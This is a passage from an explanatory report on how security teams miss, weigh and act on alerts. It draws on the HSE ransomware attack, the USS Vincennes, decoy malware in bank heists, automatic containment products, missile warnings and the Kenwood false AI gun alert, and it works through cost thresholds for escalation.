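This resembles the "everything is fine" error that De Keyser and Woods described, in which people explain away signs of trouble. Both the company and its customers had an easy explanation because earlier alarms had been false. No other event distracted them, though, and much of the delay occurred because nobody felt responsible for finding out.

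### Ireland's health service: two warnings that nobody joined

The Health Service Executive (HSE) provides Ireland's public health services. On May 14, 2021, criminals set off ransomware on its network, and the HSE had to switch off all its computer systems. Hospitals went back to pen and paper, and the recovery took more than four months. The HSE's board asked the consulting firm PwC to investigate. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) describes in unusual detail what each group of defenders saw, although it leaves out the hospitals' names.

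| Date in May | What defenders saw | How they responded |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | The HSE's antivirus software detects a tool common in ransomware attacks on six servers | The HSE doesn't notice these alerts until its security provider points them out |
| 10 | Hospital C's antivirus software detects the same tool on two machines | Its security provider rates the risk as low, and the hospital doesn't investigate |
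| 12 | The HSE's security provider reports alerts on two HSE servers and asks for a full scan | The HSE scans both |
| 12, late evening | Hospital A reports a break-in and suspects that it comes from the HSE | The HSE investigates the next day |
| 13 | The provider reports unhandled threats on at least 16 HSE systems since May 7 | The security team asks for the servers to be restarted |
| 13, about 12:45 p.m. | Two suspicious addresses reported by Hospital A turn out to belong to HSE servers | The HSE concludes that Hospital A is attacking it, and not the reverse |
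| 14, about 1 a.m. | The ransomware runs at the HSE and six hospitals | The HSE declares a critical incident at 4:41 a.m. |

An earlier warning came on March 31, when the HSE's antivirus software detected two such tools on the first computer the attackers had entered. The software was set only to monitor, so it didn't block the tools.

HSE staff investigated Hospital A's warning and reached a conclusion by early the next afternoon, about 12 hours before the ransomware ran. But they got the direction of the attack wrong, and the HSE did not call in outside investigators or the National Cyber Security Centre.

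The dates should have raised doubts that the attack began at Hospital A. The security provider's list of threats on HSE systems went back to May 7, while PwC found no sign of the attacker at Hospital A before May 11, the day the hospital's antivirus software began deleting malware. If anyone had compared the two sets of alerts, the HSE would have looked like the earlier victim. PwC found that the HSE never linked Hospital A's warning to the alerts from its provider.

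The provider wrote to the HSE's security operations team, and the wrong conclusion appears in an email between HSE teams, but PwC doesn't establish whether the people who reached that conclusion knew about the 16 systems. If they did, they fixated on one explanation despite strong evidence against it. Otherwise, each group had only part of the pattern, like SOC analysts who never see the tickets another tier has closed.

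PwC puts more weight on a lack of expertise and procedures. The HSE had more than 70,000 devices and the equivalent of 15 full-time people in its three cybersecurity teams, most of whom had general IT backgrounds. It had no security operations center, and nobody watched the antivirus alerts around the clock. Teams like these could easily miss the significance of an attack tool on several servers without being fixated on anything.

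The ransomware encrypted the server that collected the antivirus alerts, so the HSE could no longer work out which detections had reached its central console.

Hospital C's mistake is easier to identify. Its provider reasoned that the risk was low because the antivirus software had dealt with the threat. According to PwC's timeline, the software had failed to quarantine the files. The reasoning would have been poor even if the software had removed them, because an attack tool on a server that manages a hospital's user accounts is evidence that somebody put it there, and removing the tool doesn't end that person's access.

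Two organizations did much better than the HSE in the same week. Hospital A brought in an incident response company, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and tightened its firewalls. Ireland's Department of Health got a warning from its security provider on May 13, contacted the National Cyber Security Centre and installed new security software. The software blocked the ransomware on the vast majority of the department's systems. PwC judges that a similar response would probably have saved the HSE from widespread encryption.

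That comparison is better evidence than most reviews can offer, because it doesn't rely on hindsight alone. Other teams faced the same attacker with similar information and understood their alerts. But those teams had far smaller networks to protect, so the comparison doesn't prove that the HSE could have acted as fast.

### The USS Vincennes: a correct display, misread

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that automatically tracks aircraft and displays them to the crew. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time.

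The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. A crew member on the Vincennes picked up a type of identification signal that military aircraft send, and the crew came to believe the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. They warned it by radio and got no reply. As it came closer, a crew member reported that it was descending, which was consistent with an attack. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

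The data Aegis recorded contradicted the crew on both points. The airliner had been climbing steadily and had sent only a civilian signal. US Navy investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought the military signal had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. They found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress, "task fixation" and an unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. They called this distortion "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the crew had heard the contact was a fighter, some of them made later information fit that belief.

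This case is stronger evidence of fixation than the Irish one, because investigators could compare what the system had recorded with what people reported at the time. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate that was not in a gun battle, was following the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

The inquiry still had to infer what people were thinking, and the design of the displays may explain part of the error. The large screens showed where the aircraft was but not whether it was climbing. To find out, a crew member had to read altitude figures on a smaller screen and compare them over time. Later analysts noted that the system also changed the airliner's track number during the approach and gave the old number to another aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number could have received that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

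In either case, the crew acted on a wrong altitude even though Aegis had the right one, so they did not trust the automated system too much. Better detection alone would not have prevented this mistake, and it would not have helped 3CX's customers either.

### Two bank thefts with destructive software

In October 2017, thieves broke into Far Eastern International Bank in Taiwan and sent fraudulent payment instructions through SWIFT, the network that banks use for international transfers. According to McAfee's *Taiwan Bank Heist and the Role of Pseudo Ransomware*, they tried to move 60 million US dollars. The bank recovered most of it and expected to lose at most 500,000 dollars. One of the warnings came from staff at another bank, the Bank of Ceylon in Sri Lanka, who reported a suspicious transfer of 1.2 million dollars.

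The claim of a decoy comes from the security company BAE Systems. Its report *Taiwan Heist Lazarus Tools and Ransomware* (2017) examined malware samples uploaded to public collections that seemed to come from the break-in. They included tools of the North Korean group Lazarus and a rare type of ransomware, Hermes. Finextra's *BAE links Taiwanese bank attack to North Korea* explains more fully BAE's view that the ransomware may have been a distraction or a cover-up, aimed at the security team during the theft.

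BAE left both explanations open, so retellings that give only the distraction explanation go further than its researchers did. Software samples can show that ransomware was probably present, but not what the bank's staff saw first, how many of them dealt with the ransomware, or whether anyone stopped watching the payment system because of it.

The second case, at Banco de Chile, has better evidence about the order of events. On May 24, 2018, the bank disconnected 9,000 branch computers because of a virus. Thieves stole about $10 million through SWIFT. The bank's chief executive, Eduardo Ebensperger, appears to have confirmed the use of a decoy. Insurance Journal's *Bank of Chile Hit by $10 Million Cyber Heist Using SWIFT Messaging* (2018) reports that he told the newspaper La Tercera that the hackers first used a virus as a distraction.

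His own words seem to have been more cautious. In the translation in Tripwire's *Banco de Chile says virus infiltrated its computer systems stole 10m*, he says the bank found strange transactions in SWIFT and realized that the virus was "not necessarily the underlying issue". FinTech Futures' *Banco de Chile loses $10m and 9,000 hard drives in hack* (2018) quotes him as saying that the virus "wasn't all of it". In both versions, the bank dealt with the virus first and discovered the fraud afterward, but he doesn't explain what the thieves intended.

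The security company Trend Micro made a firmer claim, which Security Affairs quotes in *Crooks used a KilllDisk wiper in an attack against Banco de Chile*. Trend Micro concluded that an attack with disk-wiping software on a bank in the region was "used only as a distraction" from an attempt to reach the bank's SWIFT systems. Trend Micro didn't name the bank, and Security Affairs thought it was probably Banco de Chile. That may be right, but the same article says the attack on the unnamed bank failed, which doesn't fit well with the theft of 10 million dollars from Banco de Chile.

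Even if the virus was a decoy, it may not have caused fixation. Disconnecting the computers was a reasonable response to software that was spreading and destroying data. The bank also found the fraudulent transfers in time to begin canceling them, though some went through (four, by Tripwire's count). A decoy can help thieves by giving staff more urgent work than they can handle, even if the staff realize that something else may be happening.

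### Was it a decoy or a way of covering tracks?

Thieves can use destructive software to keep bank staff busy during a theft, or to destroy the records that staff would need to trace the money. They may well want both, and in either case a bank trying to recover will see much the same broken computers and missing data.

Timing and location can help distinguish a decoy from an attempt to destroy evidence. A decoy has to start before or during the transfers, while destroying evidence makes most sense once they are complete. A thief who wants to erase records needs to reach the machines that hold them, but a decoy works best where it will draw attention, far from the payment system. The trouble in the Chilean branches fits a decoy somewhat better, but the 9,000 machines were those the bank disconnected as a precaution. It would be more informative to know how many machines the virus damaged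 and what was on them.

A third possibility is that different attackers were responsible for the destructive software and the theft. The HSE's investigators found that one group broke in and another deployed the ransomware. The two groups were probably working in sequence toward one crime, as is common with ransomware, but the case shows why a team shouldn't assume that everything on its network at one time has the same purpose.

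Denial-of-service attacks, which make a website unavailable by flooding it with traffic, may also serve as decoys. In September 2012, the FBI and partner organizations warned American banks that some of them had suffered such attacks before and after fraudulent transfers, and that the attacks were likely a distraction for bank staff. The journalist Brian Krebs reported an example in 2013. On Christmas Eve 2012, thieves took more than $900,000 from a California construction company's account at about the same time as its bank's website came under attack.

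The argument for a decoy in these cases rests mainly on timing, and some overlap will happen by chance. If a large bank's website is attacked on ten days a year, and thieves make fraudulent transfers from its customers' accounts on 40, the two will fall on the same day about once a year (10 × 40 / 365 = 1.1) even if they are unrelated. An overlap within the same hour, at a small bank where both are rare, is much stronger evidence of a link.

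A link between the attack and the theft still wouldn't prove that the attack was meant to distract the bank's staff. Taking down the online banking site also stops customers from logging in and noticing that their money has gone, which would help the thieves even if every employee stayed alert.

It is reasonable to believe that thieves sometimes use decoys. Trend Micro and the FBI concluded this from cases they had examined, and BAE considered it likely enough to mention. We can't tell from these accounts how often decoys hold a security team's attention.

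### No clear case with an AI alert

None of these incidents shows a team fixating on an alert that an AI system had scored or sorted. At Target and the HSE, the alerts came from antivirus and intrusion detection products, and people failed to act on them or connect them. On the Vincennes, the first wrong report came from a crew member.

The clarinet lockdown in Florida and the Kenwood case involved AI alerts, but they don't fill this gap. Both were false alarms, and the accounts don't mention staff overlooking a real threat elsewhere on the grounds as a result.

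This offers little reassurance, because to recognize fixation on an AI alert, an investigator would need to know which alerts the analysts had open, for how long, and what else was waiting in the queue. Few public accounts of a breach include these details. Even PwC, which had access to internal emails and interviewed the people involved, couldn't determine who at the HSE had seen which warning.

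The older cases also suggest how an AI could repeat human mistakes. A triage agent that learns to close any alert marked "handled by antivirus" would repeat Hospital C's error on every such alert, and would do so faster than a human analyst.

### Hindsight and the missing successes

The tendency that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found in the experiments mentioned earlier is called hindsight bias. In one experiment from 1975, people read about a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told the outcome rated it as more likely than those who weren't, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they hadn't been told.

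People who investigate a missed alert have different evidence from the analyst who missed it, so the problem is not only psychological. They start from the breach and trace it back to the few alerts that mattered, while the analyst had to start from all the alerts. Forrester makes this point about Target by asking how many other alerts its analysts were getting. Without that number, we can't tell how negligent they were. Schwartz's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* quotes a similar statement from Target's spokeswoman, who said that, with the benefit of hindsight, the company was investigating whether different judgments might have changed the outcome. Target had an obvious interest in presenting it that way, but the point is fair.

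Suppose that 1,000 companies each receive an alert like Target's, and that the alert is real at ten of them. Nine hundred companies dismiss it, including nine of the ten with a real intruder. The other 100 investigate, and one of them stops an attack while 99 find nothing. The press can then truthfully report that all nine breached companies had dismissed a warning, but it won't report on the 891 that dismissed the same warning and lost nothing, or on the 99 that found nothing.

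In this example, it takes 100 investigations to prevent one breach. That is worthwhile if a breach costs more than 100 times as much as an investigation, as one on Target's scale surely would. But we can only work this out by counting the dismissed and fruitless cases, which nobody writes about. Someone who looked only at the nine breaches would think almost any amount of investigation was worth the money.

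Successes are also missing from the record because the people responsible may not know about them. An analyst who isolates a laptop in the first hour can't say whether the intruder would have gone on to encrypt a hospital's systems. A bank that deals with a virus and blocks some odd transfers on the same afternoon may record two minor incidents and never learn that one was meant to hide the other. A decoy that works perfectly leaves no record either, because nobody finds the theft. Most of the decoys we hear about helped a theft succeed but were still noticed.

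For that reason, the known cases can't tell us what share of attacks involve a decoy, or what share of teams fall for one.

The Irish review is a partial exception. We only know that Hospital A and the Department of Health acted in time because the HSE's failure was large enough to bring in PwC. But PwC doesn't report how often either organization had reacted as strongly to a false alarm. If Hospital A had been resetting thousands of passwords every few months over false alarms, its response in May 2021 would be weaker evidence of good judgment.

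## When should a team act on an alert, and when should it check first?

A team should act before it checks when waiting would probably do more harm than a needless interruption. A laptop can lose its network connection for an hour with little disruption, so fairly weak evidence is enough to isolate it. Shutting down a hospital server can harm patients, so the same evidence may justify only a smaller step and a quick check. Official guides list the factors a team should consider, but mostly leave the team to decide how much each one matters.

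### The criteria in use

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) lists six example factors for deciding which incidents to handle first and which to escalate: the importance of the affected system, the effect on operations, the effect on data, how far the attack has progressed, who the attacker seems to be, and how easily the organization could recover. It is Revision 3 of SP 800-61, the incident response guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

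The guide advises against handling incidents in the order they arrive, but gives no formula for combining the six factors. It also omits step-by-step instructions, because the details change too often and differ too much between organizations for one fixed document to cover.

*Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out a more concrete procedure for US federal civilian agencies. Before containing an intruder, an agency should consider how containment will affect its mission, its services and the evidence, how long it will take and how well it will work. But the procedure is for confirmed malicious activity that may amount to a major incident, so it offers little help with a single doubtful alert. It also builds on Revision 2 of the NIST guide, which NIST has since replaced.

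Products that automatically contain threats need more exact rules. Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption feature can cut off a device or an account during an attack without human approval.

| Criterion | Nelson and colleagues | CISA | Microsoft's automatic containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the threat is real | Verify that an incident has occurred; no figure | Confirmed malicious activity; no figure | Detectors must be right at least 99% of the time |
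| Possible harm | Importance of the system; effect on operations and data | Systems affected; the intruder's level of access | Signs that an attack is in progress |
| Speed of the threat | Stage of the attack; urgency | Different approaches for ransomware and for a stealthy intruder | Acts without waiting for approval |
| Cost of a wrong action | Trade-off between investigating and returning to normal work | Effect on mission and services | Full isolation for workstations only; narrower limits for critical servers |
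| Whether the team can undo it | How long the measure should stay in place | Duration of containment | Staff can reverse every action; isolation expires |

### Putting a price on delay

The cost threshold for escalation also works for delay. Let C be the cost of a needless interruption, and D the harm added by waiting for a check if the threat is real. If the check always gives the right answer, the team should act now when:

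p > C / (C + D)

Suppose a team has two alerts, each with a 30% chance of being real, and a check takes 30 minutes. One concerns an office laptop. Isolating it needlessly would cost about $200 in lost work. If the alert is real, waiting adds a 5% chance that the intruder spreads to other machines and does $100,000 of damage, so D is $5,000.

The other concerns the server that holds a hospital's medication records. Shutting it down would force the wards back to paper, which would delay treatment and risk wrong doses. We assume this would cost $400,000, though putting a price on harm to patients is crude. An attack that runs its course would cost $2 million more than one stopped at once, and waiting adds a 10% chance of that, so D is $200,000.

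| | Laptop | Hospital server |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the alert is real | 30% | 30% |
| Threshold for acting now | 3.8% | 67% |
| Expected cost of acting now | $140 | $280,000 |
| Expected cost of checking first | $1,500 | $60,000 |
| Longest check worth waiting for | about 3 minutes | about 140 minutes |

The team should isolate the laptop now but check the hospital server before isolating it. Waiting does 40 times as much harm with the server as with the laptop, but a needless interruption does 2,000 times as much.

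The last row assumes that harm builds up evenly over time, but it often doesn't. Ransomware may do little visible damage for weeks and then encrypt everything in a night, so a team that sees signs of encryption should discard the 140-minute figure and recalculate with a much larger D. If a check overruns, the team should decide whether to continue based on how much longer it will take, because the harm from the time already spent is the same whatever the team does next.

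In practice, people checking alerts also make mistakes. In Microsoft's email trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict dismissed 12% of the real threats it had flagged and confirmed 54% of its planted false alarms. If the people checking the server made mistakes at the same rates, checking first would cost about $276,000 instead of $60,000, hardly less than shutting the server down at once. Examining a server is a different job from sorting emails, and the checkers might do much better at it. But if the check is poor, waiting half an hour for it is barely worthwhile, even in this case.

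The team may also be able to take a third option, blocking the server's internet traffic and new administrator logins while the wards keep using the records. Suppose this costs $10,000 when it proves unnecessary and prevents 80% of the harm that waiting would add. Its threshold is then only about 6%. Doing it at once and then checking cuts the expected cost from $60,000 to $19,000, assuming the check is accurate.

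Microsoft applies the same idea to critical servers, such as domain controllers, which manage an organization's logins. *Automatic attack disruption*, a Microsoft blog post (AvivSharon, 2025), explains that isolating such a server completely could disrupt the business. Defender therefore blocks only the functions an attacker is misusing and leaves the essential ones running.

### When software acts first

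Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which a user opened a malicious file. Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds after the first detection. The decision took 102 seconds and the isolation took 26. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity, and the analyst who picked up the case found the machine already contained. Microsoft sells Defender and chose this example, but few SOCs could get an analyst to read the alert in that time, let alone act on it.

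The 99% standard is very strict for a laptop. Applied to each action, it would make sense only if a needless interruption were 99 times as bad as the harm from waiting, but in the laptop example, waiting is 25 times as bad as the interruption. Microsoft's figure is an average over what a detector has flagged, so the evidence for individual actions may be weaker. It is also Microsoft's own measurement, and it doesn't show how many attacks fall short of the standard and are left for a person to review.

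A vendor has good reason to be strict, because it can't know what every customer's machines do. LevelBlue's *Stories from the SOC* describes how SentinelOne's software stopped a program on a customer's server one evening because the program seemed to be evading detection. The program was critical to the customer's business and had run there for months. The customer didn't contact the SOC about it until the next morning.

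3CX's customers wrongly overruled a product from this same company. A team that always trusted the tool, or always trusted the people who know the network, would have been wrong in one of the two cases. LevelBlue recommends agreeing in advance which systems automated responses must never act on.

Other providers sell versions of that answer:

- Critical Insight's *Rapid Quarantine* lets a customer choose, for each machine or account, between immediate quarantine, quarantine after approval, and a phone call or message with no quarantine.
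- Rapid7 has customers list critical servers, users and devices that its analysts should not quarantine.
- Huntress' *Automated Threat Remediation* describes a service that never acts on a raw alert. Once the company's own analysts confirm an urgent threat, containment starts without the customer's approval.
- Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* offers isolation with or without an administrator's approval, and sets an expiry period for each.

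Microsoft advises against excluding machines from automatic containment because each exclusion makes an attack harder to contain. A domain controller is the machine whose mistaken isolation would harm a company most, but it is also one of the most useful to an intruder. Partial containment is better than either full isolation or a complete exemption, if the product supports it.

Setting an isolation to expire limits the damage if it was a mistake, but it can also reconnect a compromised machine that nobody has examined. The system should therefore alert someone before the isolation ends.

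At Microsoft's "semi" automation level, attack disruption still runs without manual approval, which may surprise a team that chose this level to keep a human in the loop. Staff of Trend Micro's managed service can add exceptions to detection rules without the customer's approval. The effects of an exception can last much longer than those of isolating a server, even though adding one may seem minor by comparison.

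Requiring approval is also risky. Darktrace's *Stop the clock* describes an attack on a customer whose software could act only with the security team's approval. No approval came, so the software didn't contain the attack. Darktrace reports that many customers start in this mode and switch to full autonomy within weeks. But Darktrace sells the autonomous product, and customers who switch may not have measured how often the software was wrong.

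Attackers can also use automatic containment against the organization it protects. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes how an intruder could trigger high-confidence detections to make the defenses lock out the organization's own users.

### The dispute over early containment

Containing an intruder early limits the damage, but it can also show the intruder that the defenders have noticed. CISA warns that some intruders watch how defenders respond and change their methods to avoid containment. It recommends phoning the users of compromised machines instead of emailing them, and advises against submitting malware samples to public analysis services, where the intruder might see them.

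Some early actions can also destroy evidence. Switching off a computer erases its memory, while isolating it leaves the memory intact. CISA recommends copying the memory and the disk when a machine needs forensic analysis. The day before the ransomware ran, the HSE's security team asked for its servers to be restarted. A restart erases the evidence in memory, and the intruder may still have a working password.

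The most serious objection to acting before checking is that the team may close one way in and leave others open. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) describes attackers who used Akira ransomware and broke into a manufacturer's network. After Defender contained one account they had taken over, they continued with a second account that had more privileges. In another case Microsoft describes, an intruder had already exposed credentials and planted a web shell, a hidden page on a server that accepts commands, before containment.

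These cases show that a team can't treat an incident as over once the first containment succeeds. They are not evidence against containing the first account, since leaving it alone would have given the attackers two accounts instead of one.

Some teams delay acting so they can watch an intruder, for example by steering them into a sandbox, an isolated copy of a system where nothing valuable is at risk. Nelson and colleagues advise discussing this with the legal department first, and warn that the intruder could gain more access or compromise other systems during the delay. CISA would leave this tactic to advanced SOCs.

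Whether a team acts or checks first should depend largely on how fast the harm is growing. If a spy has been copying documents for six months, one more day adds less than 1% to the time the spy has had, and the team can use that day to find every foothold and close them all at the same time. But if a criminal is about to start encrypting files, waiting another hour could let them encrypt the whole network.

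A team may not know which of these it faces. The HSE's antivirus software detected attack tools more than six weeks before the ransomware ran, and for most of that time the attackers would have looked like patient intruders. A planned delay therefore needs a condition that ends it at once, such as a large transfer of data, a newly compromised administrator account or any sign of encryption.

Waiting also doesn't guarantee that the team will find everything. If an intruder has three footholds and the team has an independent 80% chance of finding each one, it will find all three only about half the time.

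### Scope and containment at the same time

The scope of an intrusion is the machines, accounts and data that the intruder has reached. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking other possible targets for signs of attack, as well as the machines known to be affected. A team that skips this check or does it superficially may let the incident continue elsewhere indefinitely.

In the university SOC's backdoor case, isolating the device would have cut off one connection. To check the scope, an analyst would also search the logs for other machines that had contacted the same outside server, and for every machine where the device owner's account had logged in since the infection. If the account had logged in to a file server at 3 a.m., for example, isolating the device wouldn't be enough, because the intruder might already have the password. Microsoft similarly says of its own product that isolating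 only the device or only the user leaves gaps.

Investigating the first machine can take hours, so the order of work matters. Under Thread's instructions for handling Huntress reports, technicians isolate first in high or critical incidents, then continue investigating. A Huntress analyst has already reviewed the threat, so the technician should spend the time determining its scope rather than whether it is real.

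That is sensible when the provider's analysts are good, but Hospital C's provider in Ireland was wrong. A technician who checks the scope might catch such a mistake.

Reports from outside the organization warrant their own scope check. Nelson and colleagues advise taking such reports seriously, and give the example of someone claiming that one of the organization's machines is attacking theirs. The HSE received almost exactly this warning from Hospital A.

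CISA recommends returning to the analysis whenever new signs of compromise appear, and considers containment successful only when no new signs are being found. Someone therefore has to be looking across the rest of the network.

### Waiting for a second kind of sensor

Some actions would do so much harm if taken in error that a team shouldn't take them on a single source of evidence. Missile warning is the best-known example. American practice has been to look for confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor: satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's engines, and ground radars that detect the missile itself.

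Signals from different kinds of sensor are more nearly independent, because different things cause false alarms in each kind. Reflected sunlight can resemble a rocket flame in satellite data but not in radar data. In 1960, an American radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon and reported a missile attack. A heat sensor would have been unlikely to produce the same false alarm.

Two detection engines in one product offer less protection against a false alarm than two separate sources. In the QNET case, two Defender engines that Microsoft calls independent reacted within the same second to the same suspicious activity on the same computer. An unusual but harmless administrator's script might have set off both. A record from the company's firewall would have been a better second source.

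Independent sensors can also rely on shared equipment to report what they detect. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip put false reports of Soviet missiles on American command displays. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers found that neither the satellites nor the radars had detected an attack. It was reasonable to start the engines before anyone had confirmed the warning because the crews could reverse that step.

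On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command center near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

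Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he doubted the satellite system, which was new. Ground radar had not confirmed the launch either, but that meant little in the first few minutes, when real missiles would still have been below the radars' horizon. The number of missiles was better evidence because he could compare it with what a real attack would probably look like, a comparison that no reliability rating for the sensor could include.

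Stanislav Petrov later said he hadn't been certain that the alarm was false. We know he was right because no missiles arrived, but if the attack had been real, his report would have taken away some of the few minutes the Soviet leadership had to respond. A more cautious report would have said that the satellites showed five missiles and that no other sensor had confirmed them. It is unclear whether his superiors would have paid attention to the lack of confirmation, because tensions were high after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

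Waiting for confirmation misses attacks that only one sensor detects, and it takes time. A land-based missile needs about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and radar may not detect it for the first ten minutes or more. A missile from a submarine near the coast could land before a cautious commander had finished checking.

A school shooting can end before a team finishes checking the alert. At Antioch High School, a 20-second confirmation would have come after the last shot. When a threat is that fast, a team can still respond to the first signal with steps that are easy to undo, such as locking nearby doors, and require confirmation only for steps that could hurt someone.

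### A worked escalation table

The table below uses invented organizations, and its time limits are starting points for a team to adjust. Each limit runs from the alert, and the last column gives the default action if the person responsible hasn't decided by then. Without an agreed default, usually nothing happens if that person doesn't answer the phone at 2 a.m.

| Situation | Do at once | Check or decide next | Time limit | Default at the limit |
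|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak alert about an unusual login, about 1% likely to be real | Keep the alert open | Analyst looks for a second sign from a different source | 24 hours | Pass it to a senior analyst; don't close it automatically |
| Office laptop, 30% likely to be compromised | Isolate it; leave it switched on | Analyst checks the user's account and other machines | 1 hour | Keep it isolated, suspend the account and call the incident lead |
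| Hospital medication server, 30% likely to be compromised | Block internet traffic and new administrator logins | Incident lead and senior clinician decide on a shutdown | 30 minutes | Keep the partial block and call their deputies; don't shut down on this evidence alone |
| Files on several machines are being encrypted | Isolate those machines and cut links between parts of the network | Incident lead decides which essential services to reconnect | 5 minutes | Keep the links cut and call in outside responders |
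| Another organization reports an attack from your network | Save the logs and search recent alerts | Incident lead compares the dates on both sides | 1 hour | Treat it as a break-in on your own network |
| Camera alert for a gun, unclear image | Lock nearby doors; keep people away | Guard checks a second camera | 15 seconds | Call the police and tell them that nobody has confirmed a gun |
| A door or camera fails while guards are handling another alert | Send someone who isn't working on the first alert | That person reports what is there | 2 minutes | Treat it as a second incident and call for more staff |

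One more good piece of evidence would change the server's row. To raise the chance of a real attack from 30% to 67%, the level that justifies a shutdown, the team needs a sign that is about five times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm and that doesn't share a cause with the first alert.

The default for the gun alert is the hardest to defend because it sends armed officers to a school over an image that nobody could interpret. The object may be harmless, like the clarinet. A longer time limit for review would prevent some of those calls but delay the police if the gun is real. A school should agree on the limit with its local police beforehand, and on what officers will do differently when told that the gun is unconfirmed.

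## Who can call off a response, and how does everyone learn of it?

People who can cancel an alert often can't call off the response to it, and the responders may never hear about the cancellation. At Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, three officials dismissed a false gun alert triggered by a bag of chips within two minutes. Armed police still arrived 17 minutes later and handcuffed students.

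### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside the school with three friends for a ride home after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. The school's Omnilert software flagged an object in his hand as a possible gun, and Omnilert's reviewers forwarded the alert. According to the lawsuit the students later filed, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%.

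The official times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), issued jointly with the county police. The 7:21 entry comes from the lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police official who works with schools review the alert and cancel it |
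| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 (alleged) | The police send officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes what happened next, according to the lawsuit. At least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran toward the students, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four students to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert."

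Accounts differ on when the alert was canceled. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the police search, but the official timeline and Omnilert place it within about two minutes of the alert. The confusion may come from the principal's letter to parents, which WMAR-2 News' *'I don't think a chip bag should be mistaken for a gun'* reprints. The letter says the safety department canceled the alert "after confirming there was no weapon", which a reader could easily take to refer to the police search.

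### What the Inspector General found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints and published its findings in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner quotes the report at length. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department.

The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The report says zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation message. The principal said she watched the video, tried to reach safety staff and spoke with the police before she noticed the cancellation. By then, the police had cleared the school grounds.

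The district told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but it provided no attendance records, so the investigators couldn't confirm this. They found that there had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training.

The Inspector General made three recommendations:

- The district's safety office should review how many people receive alerts.
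- Staff should use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.
- The district should train its executive staff and the county police on the alert procedures twice a year.

The district agreed to adopt them and said it had already retrained all administrators and its police partners. It had earlier planned to add reminders to the yearly safety training and have administrators take any concerns directly to senior staff.

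WMAR-2 News also reports the finding that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. This seems to me the most important finding, and none of the three recommendations deals with it directly. The app may help a principal notice a cancellation, but a patrol officer on the way to a school still depends on what the precinct says over the radio.

The Inspector General also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software looks for objects and doesn't consider a person's race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather rejects this finding and doubts that the principal would have called the police about white students. Software that never receives a student's race could still make more mistakes with darker skin, and only a comparison of false alarm rates would show whether it does. No test of the software can show whether race affected the principal's decision.

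### The district, Omnilert and the lawsuit

Superintendent Myriam Rogers said the program had done its job by raising an alert for people to check. Her description is accurate for the first two minutes. Under the district's procedure, only its safety department can validate or cancel an alert and notify the police. Principals are notified only for awareness, so this principal had no authority to validate the alert.

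The district can control who closes an alert, but people outside its safety office can still start a response by phoning the police. The procedure can't prevent that, and it shouldn't, because a teacher who sees a gun in a corridor needs to be able to call at once.

Omnilert first said that its system had operated as designed and that its involvement ended when the event was marked as resolved. In a later, more apologetic statement in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the company said that the students' ordeal should not have happened, but that everyone who received the alert was notified of the cancellation. This doesn't contradict the Inspector General, whose account concerns what the principal noticed rather than what Omnilert's system sent.

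The students sued the company, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials on November 17, 2026, in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which helps represent the students, summarizes the case in *Omnilert*. The students allege that the police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures, and that Omnilert was negligent. They want damages and an order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The court has not ruled on the allegations, and the district and the police have declined to comment on them.

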